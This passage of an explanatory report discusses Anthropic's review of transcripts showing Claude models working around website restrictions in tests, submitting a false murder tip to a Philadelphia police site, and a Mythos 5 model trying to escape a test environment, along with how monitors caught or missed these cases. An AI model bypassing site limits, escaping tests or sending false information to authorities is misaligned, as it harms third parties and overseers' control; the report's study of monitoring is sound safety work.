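No one asked Claude to attack anything in these tasks. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company considers the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had "minimal real-world impact". Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

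Anthropic presents the cases as examples, so the four categories do not show how often Claude does these things. According to Park, the company found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts from July onwards. It started with security tests that should have been offline, moved on to tests with deliberate internet access, and then looked for milder behaviour. It is now searching lower-risk transcripts, records of its own staff's use of Claude, and training tasks with internet access. The operator of one link-shortening service also noticed the fourth behaviour without the help of Anthropic's records, and reported it.

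Many of the cases came from tests partly because there are so many tests. Park explains that Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time. If a model misuses a website once in 5,000 runs, a company that runs 20 tasks 1,000 times each should expect about four cases, each involving a real website if the tests use the live internet.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. Park adds that the suspension will last until the company has checked its security and monitoring. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models so that such behaviour is less likely.

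The suspension protects strangers from the tests, but a realistic imitation of the web is hard to build for a test of finding obscure information. A company that uses an imitation also can't fairly compare its scores with those of models tested on the real web. The tests also first revealed much of this behaviour, and customers' agents will still use real websites. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but it accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

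### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July someone at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that asks the public for information. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a murder listed there.

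The general type of failure was easy to foresee, though nobody could have been expected to list "sends a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police" beforehand. The model had been told to perform tasks on whatever webpage came up, many webpages contain forms, and some forms go to people who act on them. A team that asked what would happen if the page belonged to a hospital or a court would have had good reason to let the model fill in forms but not submit them.

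The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so no detective spent time on it. That was lucky, because Anthropic had no control over the site's filter, and a more convincing tip might have got through.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police found the tip in the site's records only after they were notified. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). They also told the press that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

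The complaint about the delay is fair. The tip did no harm because of the spam filter, but Anthropic couldn't have relied on that before it knew the tip existed. If a detective had followed up on the tip, 81 days would have been far too long to wait for a correction.

### From a search to a monitor

The method behind these reviews would work for much smaller organisations. The appliance shop could search six months of its chatbot's records for every order that received two refunds. Suppose it finds 40. Staff read them and find that 25 followed a payment timeout, 12 came from customers who had two chat windows open, and 3 have no obvious cause. The shop adds the first two groups to its list of failure modes and sets the software to hold any second refund until a person approves it. It also has reason to search again with a different question, because three cases remain unexplained.

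Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog makes a similar case for collecting concrete examples. Once developers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes the company made after the security incidents. A new monitor watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

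Incidents found by a search can also be used to test monitors. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, and the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A search that uses a language model to read transcripts could make the same mistake, although Anthropic's wider search did find this incident.

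### What a search of records cannot find

A search can't find events that were never recorded or whose records have been deleted. At the NHS trust where the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days, the raw data on an 81-day-old event would already have been deleted. Records can also be incomplete from the start. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

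What a search finds also depends on the description of what to look for. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts included many from tests unrelated to security, so the police tip may have been among them. But a reviewer looking for break-ins would have had little reason to flag a form that Claude had filled in and sent in the ordinary way. Anthropic had a category for such forms only after it looked for milder behaviour.

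A search of records can also find a failure only after it has happened. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a monitor built from it can help only organisations whose systems a model reaches later. Anthropic says its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. The tests now include this kind of exercise, but the company expects that other gaps remain.
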